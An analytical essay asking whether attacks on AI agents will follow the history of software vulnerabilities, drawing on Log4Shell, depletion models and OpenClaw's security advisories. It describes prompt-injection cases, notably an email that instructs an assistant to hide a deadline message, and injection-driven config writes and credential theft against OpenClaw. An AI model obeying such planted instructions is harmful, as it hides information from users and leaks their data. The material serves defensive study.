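# Will attacks on AI agents follow the history of software vulnerabilities?

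## The life of a software vulnerability and the parts of an AI agent

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break the security rules of the system it runs on. Security teams have kept dated records of such flaws since the 1990s, including who found them, when the fix came out, when the attacks started and, less consistently, when the attacks stopped. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and permissions that let it act, together with the software that runs it. For example, an agent can read receipts and file an expense claim, rather than just explain how to fill one in as a chatbot would.

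Agents are software, so they have ordinary software bugs. Unlike a spreadsheet, they can also be redirected by text they read, and a sentence in an email may be enough. Whether past records of software vulnerabilities help to forecast attacks on agents depends on how much of agents' security trouble comes from ordinary bugs. That is easier to judge after following one ordinary vulnerability from beginning to end.

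### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to log their own activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigates major cyber incidents, gives the dates in its first report, *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

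In July 2013 an outside contributor asked for a new feature and supplied the code, which the project team accepted. The feature let Log4j look up data elsewhere while it wrote a log entry, but didn't properly limit where it could look. An attacker who could get chosen text into a log could therefore make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The flaw remained for eight years. The Board thought that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught it in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for one.

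On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a proof of concept (a working demonstration). This was private disclosure, in which the developer hears first and gets time to write a patch. But Log4j's developers work in the open, so anyone could watch the fix take shape from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a partly redacted screenshot of an exploit. The next day Apache rushed out version 2.15.0, and the flaw's CVE number, CVE-2021-44228, became public. CVE is a catalogue that gives each disclosed software vulnerability its own number. The flaw, which most people call Log4Shell, had a severity score of 10 out of 10.

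Reports of attacks were circulating on Twitter before the official release. Log4Shell was therefore a zero-day, a vulnerability exploited before its developer has a fix available, though the attacks preceded the fix by only about a day. (One company traced activity back to 1 December, but thought it looked like someone testing the engineer's demonstration.) The time to exploit is the interval from disclosure or patch to the first known attack. For Log4Shell, it was a matter of hours measured from the public post, about minus one day from the patch, and roughly two weeks from the private email. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same starting point. Five days after the public disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts a second.

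CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added Log4Shell to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 24 December to patch it, according to Vumetric's *Second Log4j Vulnerability (CVE-2021-45046) Discovered* (2021). A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a catalogued vulnerability with evidence of use in real attacks. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own KEV list, which differs from CISA's.

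The catalogue entry reproduced in Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021) describes the 2.15.0 fix as incomplete in certain non-default configurations, some of which still let an attacker run code. From here on, "incomplete fix" means a patch that stops the reported attack but leaves another route to the same harm. Version 2.16.0 addressed the problem by removing the lookup feature from log messages. Researchers examining the same component then found further flaws that required versions 2.17.0 and 2.17.1, so a team that kept up had to install four upgrades in under three weeks.

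Many teams did not know where to install them. Apache has no list of who uses Log4j, and programs often contain it only because some other component does. One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on the response. The time between a fix becoming available and its being in force on the systems that need it is the defender lag, and for Log4j it has a very long tail:

- On 16 February 2022, two months after the patch, 39% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, a figure from the software supply-chain firm Sonatype that Rapid7's *Log4Shell 2 Months Later* (2022) relayed.
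- In 2025 the share was about 13%, or some 40 million downloads out of nearly 300 million, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025).
- In December 2023 the testing firm Veracode looked at applications instead. Of more than 38,000 using Log4j, 2.8% ran a version with the original flaw, as ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* recounts.

These numbers measure different things. One neglected build server may download the same old version repeatedly, so the download shares probably overstate how many running systems are exposed. But none of the series reaches zero. Sonatype blames habit more than ignorance, saying that developers set a version number once and copy the file into the next project, and that nobody is responsible for revisiting it.

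The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. The board was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it treated this finding as tentative because nobody keeps an authoritative count of attacks.

### Attacks that continue after the patch

Log4Shell was extreme in scale, but *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) had described the same slow tail two decades earlier. The paper used incident records from the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of computer break-ins.

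Their model gives a vulnerability seven possible states. Birth is when a flawed product goes into use. Discovery and disclosure follow, always in that order. After that come correction (a fix exists), publicity (the vulnerability becomes widely known), scripting (someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it) and death, when so few exploitable systems remain that they no longer matter. Correction, publicity and scripting can happen in any order. A computer moves between three conditions: hardened when it has every security fix, vulnerable when it lacks at least one, and compromised once an attacker has got in. The "window" is the time a computer spends vulnerable.

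The common-sense expectation was that break-ins would climb after a vulnerability was discovered, peak around the release of the patch and then fall. The study covered the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents in the records for 1996 to 1999. It counted an incident only if the summary gave clear evidence of a successful intrusion through that vulnerability.

The flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers, became public in February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. A script for exploiting it appeared in June. Intrusions rose sharply only in August, six months after the fix, and continued until November 1998. The fix for a flaw in a widely used mail server was announced in the same message as the flaw, but intrusions followed much the same pattern. BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, had the shortest period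 of successful attacks, about six months. The researchers attributed this to administrators taking better care of a basic part of the internet's infrastructure, but still thought six months was far too long.

In all three cases the patch existed at least a month before sites began reporting intrusions. So the script did more than the disclosure to trigger mass attacks, and up-to-date patching would have stopped almost every intrusion in the sample. The paper concedes that these were mostly nuisance attacks by unskilled people, and that better attackers would probably still have got in.

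The sample may be unrepresentative. Sites chose whether to report incidents, and attackers and administrators both lose interest in old flaws, which reduces the number of reports in later months. Skilled intruders who left no trace are missing, and there were unconfirmed rumours that people had known about the BIND flaw for months before the advisory. The study also covers only the three most-reported vulnerabilities, so its curves describe flaws that attackers exploited heavily. They don't show how many flaws attackers ignore, which is important for forecasting.

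In a companion paper, Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, fitted a curve to the same records:

$$C = I + S\sqrt{M}$$

Here $C$ is the number of incidents reported so far, $M is how many months the wave of attacks has been running, and the constants $I$ and $S$ differ for each flaw. Because of the square root, incidents keep arriving but more and more slowly. The twelve months after month four bring as many as the first four months did. Two later flaws also seemed to fit the formula. Researchers could use the early reports to predict how big a wave would get, but not how long it would last. The same paper calls a flaw "reincarnated" when developers fix it and then accidentally put it back in a later version.

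### What an agent is made of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or the model needs to ask someone. Separating the agent into five parts makes an attack easier to follow.

The model takes in text, and often images, and outputs text, including requests to use tools. The agent framework is ordinary program code that passes inputs to the model and carries out those requests. Tools include a mailbox, a browser or a command line, and permissions determine what each tool can access. Stored memory keeps notes from one session to the next.

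*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this arrangement to an operating system, with tools as the system calls (a program's controlled requests for the system to do something) and the model's working text as the program's memory. The comparison is useful but has a limit. An operating system keeps track of which program made a request, while a model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool results usually go back to the model with no mark of how far to trust them. The least trusted source can therefore end up with the user's authority.

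Prompt injection takes advantage of this by giving a model hostile instructions as input. The injection is indirect when an attacker hides the instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario, built for a public attack competition, that shows the whole path of an attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The model requests a call to the mail-reading tool, and the framework runs it. The tool returns the inbox, which includes a fake marketing message with instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the model requests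 that the email be marked as read, and the framework does this because the assistant has permission. The user gets a neat summary that leaves out the email, and so misses the deadline.

All the ordinary code in that story worked as intended. Some attacks of this general kind succeeded against each of the 13 models in the competition, which were leading models of 2025. Attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, so attacks would usually be harder in real conditions.

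Adding parts to an agent increases the damage an attack can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email are each harmless alone but can be used together to steal files. If the agent has stored memory, a hostile instruction can enter in one session and take effect weeks later in another. Chu notes that neither session then contains evidence of the whole attack.

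### Three kinds of flaw

Problems with an AI agent differ in what someone would have to change to fix them. This difference matters most for forecasting, and calling every problem an "AI vulnerability" hides it.

An ordinary code flaw is a programming error in agent software that an attacker can exploit without the model taking part. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a widely used model library that would run an attacker's code while loading a malicious model file. The attack works without any output from the model, and only the setting of the bug is new.

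A model-mediated flaw is a software flaw that a code change can fix but that an attacker can exploit only through the model's output or choices. In the agent framework Langroid, for example, an attacker could get the model to write a malicious formula, which the framework ran as code. Ma and colleagues sort these flaws by what the model does. It may write code or database queries that the software runs, choose a tool and its settings, or produce output that the software displays or interprets unsafely.

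A model weakness is a trained model's tendency to follow instructions in hostile text, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The email scenario is an example. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic for attacks and listens to outside testers, but says these safeguards together are "not a guarantee".

The line between model-mediated flaws and model weaknesses is less clear than the definitions suggest. A model-mediated flaw is in effect a model weakness that exposes badly guarded code, and the patch goes on the code. After a repair to a case like Langroid's, an attacker may still be able to get the model to write the malicious formula, but the formula no longer does anything. Developers could similarly make the email assistant ask the user before it marks anything as read. That would limit the harm without making the model any harder to trick, though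 it would interrupt the user more often.

### What a forecast has to predict

"Will agents follow the history of software?" is too vague to be right or wrong. It gets more useful when split into quantities that somebody could predict and later check:

- Rate of discovery: how many new flaws people find in a given period. A rise may mean worse software or merely more people looking, as in the weeks after Log4Shell.
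- Time to exploit, with the clock stated.
- Quality of fixes: how often a patch turns out to be incomplete, and how many attempts a lasting repair takes.
- Defender lag, preferably as a distribution. An average would hide the tail of systems that nobody ever updates.
- Share of flaws attacked: what fraction of disclosed flaws attackers ever use. Three notorious cases from the 1990s can't supply this number.
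- Losses: money, data or working time. These are the hardest to observe, since victims often keep quiet.

Some of these fit together by simple arithmetic. Suppose a fix arrives $F$ days after disclosure, a particular system gets it $L$ days after that, and attacks begin $T$ days after disclosure. The system is then exposed to attack for

$$W = F + L - T$$

days, or not at all if the sum is negative. For Log4Shell $F$ was about one day and $T$ close to zero, so for a company that took two months to patch, nearly all of $W$ was its own lag. Faster attackers could hardly have made things worse for that company, and faster patching would have helped a great deal. An incomplete fix adds to $F$, because the repair that counts comes later. With an ordinary code flaw or a model-mediated flaw in an agent, one can fill in the same three numbers. With a model weakness it isn't obvious that $F$ has a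 value at all.

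## How many agent flaws are ordinary software bugs

The history of software vulnerabilities applies most directly to ordinary code flaws and model-mediated flaws, since developers can fix both by changing code. Two sources help estimate what share of agent flaws these make up: a sample of flaws from across AI software, and the hundreds of reports that researchers have filed against OpenClaw, a very popular agent. In both, most of the catalogued flaws are in code. This is weaker evidence about risk than it seems, because catalogues rarely include reports about the model itself.

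### A sample from across AI software

Ma and colleagues studied all 230 open-source components on the target list of Huntr, a platform that pays people to find bugs in AI software. They looked these up in three public databases: the US National Vulnerability Database, the advisory database of the code-hosting site GitHub, and OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities). After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025. Five security researchers independently labelled each one by tracing how an attacker's input reached the dangerous operation and checking whether a language model had to do anything along the way.

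Of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, 2,772 were set aside as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were ordinary code flaws in software built around a model, and 41 were model-mediated.

The 41 model-mediated vulnerabilities are 1.4% of the 2,888 or 35% of the 116. The smaller figure isn't much use for agents, because Huntr's list includes general computing libraries and most of the other 2,772 vulnerabilities presumably come from software with no language model. The 35% is closer to what the developers of an agent would see, though it may be a little low, since the researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41. They also cite an older collection, LLMSCBench, in which only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities needed a model. Ordinary bugs are the majority in all three counts.

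In 20 of the 41 model-mediated flaws, the model wrote code or an expression that the software then ran. In seven it wrote a database query, and in another seven it chose a tool or filled in the tool's settings. In four the software displayed the model's output unsafely, and in three it parsed the output incorrectly. Four standard classes of injection and execution weakness account for 65.9% of the 41 flaws, and programmers were dealing with those classes long before language models existed. The difference now is that the hostile text comes from the model, a component the programmer was inclined to trust.

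Model-mediated flaws also tend to be severe. Of the 41, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical, the top rating. The body of the paper puts this share 28.8 percentage points above the average for ordinary flaws in AI software and 35.1 points above conventional software, which implies critical shares of about 22% and 16% in those groups. The abstract gives smaller gaps of 15.5 and 30.3 points, but the body's figures are preferable because they come with the distributions they summarise. Some of the difference probably reflects the type of flaw more than the model's involvement, since flaws that let an attacker run code get high severity scores and about half of the 41 do that.

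### How hard model-mediated flaws are to repair

The same study tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws. It tried all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models, giving each a description of the vulnerability without hints about the solution. A patch counted as a success only if the software still built, every variant of the attack failed and all the tested features kept working. The attack tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model. This design is sensible for this kind of flaw because it assumes the attacker has already tricked the model and checks whether the code still blocks the attack.

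On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws, which was 10.8 percentage points below their rate for ordinary flaws in AI software and 15.5 points below their rate for conventional flaws. The most common failure was a patch that kept the features working but left some route for the attack. These patches made up 27% to 44% of failed attempts, depending on the tool. Another 11% to 25% of failed attempts stopped the attack by breaking a feature.

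LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, ran database queries that a model had written, so an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the machine. A patch written by an AI tool searched the query for forbidden words, which also blocked harmless queries that contained one. LlamaIndex's developers instead had the database refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded. The median human-written patch for a model-mediated flaw changed 43 lines, compared with 14 for an ordinary flaw in AI software.

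The size of the repair gap is less certain than its direction. The best combination of tool and model for model-mediated flaws, OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 (54%) and nearly the same share of ordinary ones, 42 of the 75 (56%). In Ma and colleagues' regression without controls, the odds of repairing a model-mediated flaw were 0.58 times the odds for an ordinary one (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). With all controls included, among them programming language, severity and year, the ratio rises to 0.78. The paper gives no interval for that figure, so the remaining gap might be due to chance.

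Results for the rarer types of flaw are even less informative. The tool repaired none of the unsafe-display flaws in 15 of the 20 combinations, but there were at most four to repair. The models date from 2024 to spring 2026, so the success rates are already old.

The bigger patches and one-sided repairs suggest a longer wait for a fix ($F$ in the exposure formula) and more incomplete fixes. This is an inference, because the study didn't time any human developers.

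### OpenClaw's advisories

More people have looked for vulnerabilities in OpenClaw than in almost any other agent. It is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 3 March 2026 it was the most-starred software project on GitHub (Li, Shu et al., 2026, *ASTELD*).

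*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 security advisories (notices that describe a vulnerability) from between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 in the first 17 days. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and the remaining 247 arrived over the next six and a half weeks.

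| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks logins and passes messages between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | Connect to 15 messaging platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's choices into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Separates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
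| Plug-ins and skills | Load add-ons that other people wrote | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three smaller parts | | 6 | 1.3% |

The command filter accounted for 46 of the 190 advisories as of February, more than any other category. It compares the text of a command with a list of what the owner has approved. Between 22 and 24 February, the developers patched three ways round it as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to one design assumption, that the text of a command shows what the command will do. This is often wrong, because the shell (the program that runs commands) can join up pieces of text before acting on them, some programs can stand in for many others, and options have abbreviations that mean the same thing. The developers had to add a new module to deal with programs that can stand in for others, because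 the original design couldn't account for them.

Many of the 77 advisories describe the same mistake, found by different people, and many more could follow until the developers drop the assumption behind it.

The table sorts flaws by where they are, not by whether the model takes part. A command filter matters chiefly when the model issues a command it shouldn't, so many of those 77 flaws may be model-mediated. Conversely, developers fixed a few of the context-window flaws in code. For example, OpenClaw used to pass a message from one agent session to another as if the user had typed it, and the developers now attach a label giving its origin. The label helps only to the extent that the model takes it into account. Nobody seems to have applied Ma and colleagues' test to all 470 advisories, so OpenClaw's model-mediated share is unknown, though it is very unlikely to be as low as 2.3%.

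Later counts are higher. OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by 30 April, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, counted 602 by 15 May and recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of them. They regard the flaws in this layer as ordinary software faults in a program with unusual authority, since it controls the owner's files, command line and stored passwords.

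*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports 629 OpenClaw entries among GitHub's reviewed advisories by 23 September. That is a different measure from the May figure, so the small rise since then doesn't show that discoveries had nearly stopped. An audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, many involving permissions and identity, according to ClawBeat's summary, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Totals depend heavily on who is counting. For April, Suwansathit and colleagues had 470 advisories, while Li and colleagues cite public trackers with "100+" advisories and "10+" CVE numbers.

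### One flaw of each kind

OpenClaw's owner can list the people allowed to give it orders. On the messaging platform Nextcloud Talk, each user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change. OpenClaw used to accept a match on either, so a stranger could pass the check by taking the display name of an approved contact. This is an ordinary code flaw, because the model plays no part in the check and a better model would not have prevented the flaw.

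OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by deleting the comparison of names. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in the February set with the same mistake on different platforms. The project's own Telegram test had treated matching by username as a feature, so the developers reversed the result it expected. They also wrote a tool to convert old lists of usernames into permanent IDs, because the update would otherwise have locked out people whom owners had approved. Owners then had to install the new version. Any chat program of the past twenty years could have had this kind of flaw and been fixed in the same way.

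In the model-mediated example, a tool lets the model change OpenClaw's own settings. A guard blocked changes to sensitive settings using a list that the developers maintained by hand, but the list fell behind as they added settings, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. An attacker could then use prompt injection to make the model do lasting damage to settings that control, for instance, how commands run or where credentials go. Rapid7 lists what appears to be the same flaw as CVE-2026-45001 and gives 2026.4.20 as the first fixed version.

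Here the model's developer could make the model harder to trick, but only OpenClaw's developers could close the flaw, by completing the guard.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model weakness. The study tested OpenClaw and five related products with 205 attack cases. When OpenClaw used Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requests that looked like debugging or a permissions check were more likely to get through. Attacks aimed at credentials succeeded 28.57% of the time, and attempts to send data out 20%. When OpenClaw used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini instead, no attempt to send data out succeeded.

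Moonshot could reduce the tendency when it trains a later model. An owner could switch models or remove the agent's access to credentials, and OpenClaw's developers could add an approval step.

The exact percentages are unreliable because the samples are small. The study spreads 205 cases over 13 categories, about 16 each on average, and a figure like 28.57% is what two successes in seven would give. But the comparison does show, as a list of advisories can't, that changing the model altered the risk while OpenClaw's code, and so its number of known bugs, stayed the same. The framework also matters. KimiClaw, a product built on OpenClaw, let attackers spread to other machines in 66.67% of attempts, against 8.33% for OpenClaw with the same Kimi model.

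### What the catalogues leave out

The 2.3% in the table is low at least partly because of OpenClaw's reporting rules, so it doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor problem for the project. OpenClaw's security documentation has a list headed "Not vulnerabilities by design". The first item covers reports that demonstrate a prompt injection but no way past a login, a policy or the sandbox. Maintainers usually close these reports without action. The list was still in the documentation in August 2026.

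As a rule for deciding what to patch, this is reasonable. Everyone on the project knows that models can be tricked, and one more demonstration gives the developers nothing to change. The settings flaw qualified because the tricked model got past a guard that was supposed to hold. But the same rule makes the published advisories a poor guide to how common injection is. Suppose researchers send in 100 reports of code flaws and 100 of pure prompt injection, and the maintainers publish 90 of the first and 2 of the second. Injection would then make up about 2% of the published list, although it was half of what people reported. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real ones.)

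Research based on the catalogues has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues exclude failures that depend on the model's judgement, and Ma and colleagues exclude the question of whether an attacker can trick the model. These exclusions make sense for studies of code, but they mean that neither study can show how much of the risk to agents comes from code.

Even if a catalogue included model weaknesses, they would be hard to count. In the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues analysed, some attacks succeeded against all 13 models. A catalogue could count each such attack as one entry, as 13 entries (one per model), or as one for every wording that worked. Code flaws are easier to count because each has a specific place where it is fixed, although the 13 advisories about names show that even this unit is imprecise.

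The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look and what they look for. AISLE, a security company, reported that its AI system, which searches source code for flaws, had found the flaws behind 15 of the first 73 OpenClaw advisories within a couple of weeks.

However, many reports are wrong. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April and closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that claimed to be critical. Steinberger explains this by saying that a CVE against such a famous project is "a career trophy". That is plausible, but the project is judging reports about itself, and its rules probably led it to close some working prompt injections as invalid.

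For these reasons, model weaknesses could make up a small share of the catalogue but a large share of the risk. An attacker can exploit a code flaw only on systems that haven't installed the fix, whereas anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to exploit a model weakness. Records of real attacks on AI products would be better evidence of the risk than any count of advisories.

One study looked beyond the advisories. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They combined these with 180 security issues from the project's GitHub page. Among concerns about injection, Reddit users wrote mostly about prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often recorded missing checks on input.

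Across both sources, injection of all kinds made up 16.7% of the 521 weaknesses the researchers identified. That is well above 2.3%, though the categories differ and a Reddit post may describe a worry instead of an event. The largest group by a wide margin, at 35.3%, was access control failures, such as gateways open to the internet and agents with broader permissions than their owners intended. Some of these are bugs and others are bad settings, but both are ordinary security failures. Such failures also come first in this sample, where nobody had screened out prompt injection, so their prominence is not just a result of the catalogues' counting methods.

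## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each one that defenders find and fix leaves fewer for attackers. Searching gets harder for both sides, and defenders gain over time. If the number is practically unlimited, fixing a flaw leaves attackers with about as many to exploit as before. Researchers were debating which description fits ordinary software two decades before AI agents were in use.

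### A model of depletion

The simplest model gives a program $N$ flaws and assumes that searchers find each one at the same constant rate, $\lambda$ a year. After $t$ years they have found, on average,

$$N(1-e^{-\lambda t})$$

of them. With 100 flaws and a rate of 0.5, searchers find about 39 in the first year, 24 in the second and 14 in the third, which leaves about 22. Nobody can observe $N$. Analysts have to infer it from how fast the yearly counts fall, and if the counts don't fall, they can't tell a very large stock from an unlimited one.

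The counts also depend on search effort. Suppose the rate doubles in the second year because twice as many people are looking. They find 38 flaws instead of 24, so the yearly count stays almost flat even though more than three-quarters of the stock is gone. OpenClaw's waves of advisories are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Two studies of old software

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) fitted this model to ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. ICAT recorded which versions of a program had a flaw but not when the flaw was introduced, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest affected version.

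Rescorla looked closely at four releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant fall in discoveries for any of them, and the Windows figures were so irregular that the exponential fit failed. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

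Pooling all 1,391 datable flaws produced only a slow decline, even though pooling exaggerates depletion. A program released in 2000, for example, can't have contributed any five-year-old flaws by 2003. The paper gives a flaw's half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and its fitted constant implies 2.8. Severe flaws were depleted no faster than the rest. Rescorla concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case searching for flaws was doing little to improve the software.

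*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) used better dates, taken from the source code itself, for when each flaw was introduced. The study covered 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years from May 1998. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers put security first, so if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

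People reported 140 flaws in that time, and 62% of these were already in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only a logarithmic one fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of reports falls more slowly in the later stages than in the exponential model above. They used it to estimate that searchers had found 67.6% of the original flaws, and that the average gap between reports had grown from 20 days to 42.

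OpenBSD's supply of original flaws shrank, but slowly. Half of the reported ones took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer because the count leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla failed to detect a decline but did not show that there was none. In OpenBSD the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, whereas Rescorla had about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. A decline as slow as OpenBSD's could easily have gone undetected in both. Short records are a less likely explanation for Windows NT and Solaris, which each had nearly seven years of data. Their supply of flaws may not have been shrinking, or more people may have been searching. Neither study could measure effort, so some of OpenBSD's decline may also reflect searchers losing interest in old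 code.

Later work mostly supports slow depletion. Ozment had earlier reported faster depletion in OpenBSD, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but later added a correction saying that it starts later and is slower. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable with age.

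### New code refills the stock

Shi and colleagues also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Programs in use usually keep changing, so new code can keep adding flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's data, later versions introduced 53 of the 140 flaws. OpenBSD 2.4 alone introduced 14 in about 420,000 new or altered lines, nearly four times as many flaws per line as in the original code. Some of the new code handled encryption and key exchange, so the higher rate may reflect more people searching it rather than worse code.

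The model needs one more term to allow for this. If developers add $r$ flaws a year, the stock $S$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r - \lambda S$$

and settles at $r/\lambda$, where the two flows balance. Add 20 new flaws a year to the earlier example and searchers find about 44, 34 and 29 in the first three years, drifting down towards 20. The stock levels off at 40. If the search rate then doubled for good, the stock would fall to 20, but after a temporary rise searchers would again find 20 flaws a year, because in the long run they can't find more than developers put in. Once things have settled, a steady stream of advisories therefore measures how fast developers add flaws. It doesn't measure how many are left.

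OpenBSD was unusually well placed to run down its stock of flaws, because at least 61% of its code was unchanged after seven and a half years. Agent frameworks have been far less stable. OpenClaw went from a weekend project to connections with 15 messaging platforms in under six months, so its $r$ is probably high. Flaws in its code could keep turning up for years even if its developers fix each one promptly.

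### How often two people find the same flaw

A defender who finds a flaw deprives attackers of something only if attackers would have found it too. Rescorla turned this into a comparison of costs. Publishing a flaw lets attackers break into systems whose owners haven't patched, at a cost $C_{pub}$. If the finder stays silent, there may be no attacks at all. But with probability $p$ an attacker finds the flaw independently and uses it in secret, at a cost $C_{priv}$, and the public wave follows later anyway. Disclosure then reduces expected losses only if

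$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

When Rescorla defended the argument on a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his long experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon at the think tank RAND, defined the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. RAND studied about 200 zero-days, using data from a company that sells them to governments and other customers, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. On average a flaw lasted 6.9 years before someone disclosed it or an upgrade removed it by accident.

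CyberScoop reported a collision rate of 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. A steady 5.7% a year would have produced 56% after 14 years. The sample of flaws is small, so the difference may not mean much, but it would fit a stock in which some flaws are far harder to find than others, contrary to the assumption in the simple model that all flaws are found at the same rate.

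By Rescorla's inequality, at 5.7%, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret exploitation would cost more than 16 times as much as the wave of public exploitation after disclosure. At 40%, secret exploitation would only have to cost one and a half times as much. Both figures assume slow patching. If everybody installed fixes at once, $C_{pub}$ would be close to zero and disclosure would nearly always be worthwhile.

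RAND's rates may also not be typical of flaws in general, because a company that sells zero-days has good reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the zero-day supplier Exodus, put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry about how often a rival finds the same flaws and also keeps them secret.

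All of RAND's data predate AI systems that search code for flaws. These systems may independently find the same flaws more often than people do, particularly if they run on similar models. VulnCheck noted that the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported the same one.

### What AI search has done to the stock

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 findings.

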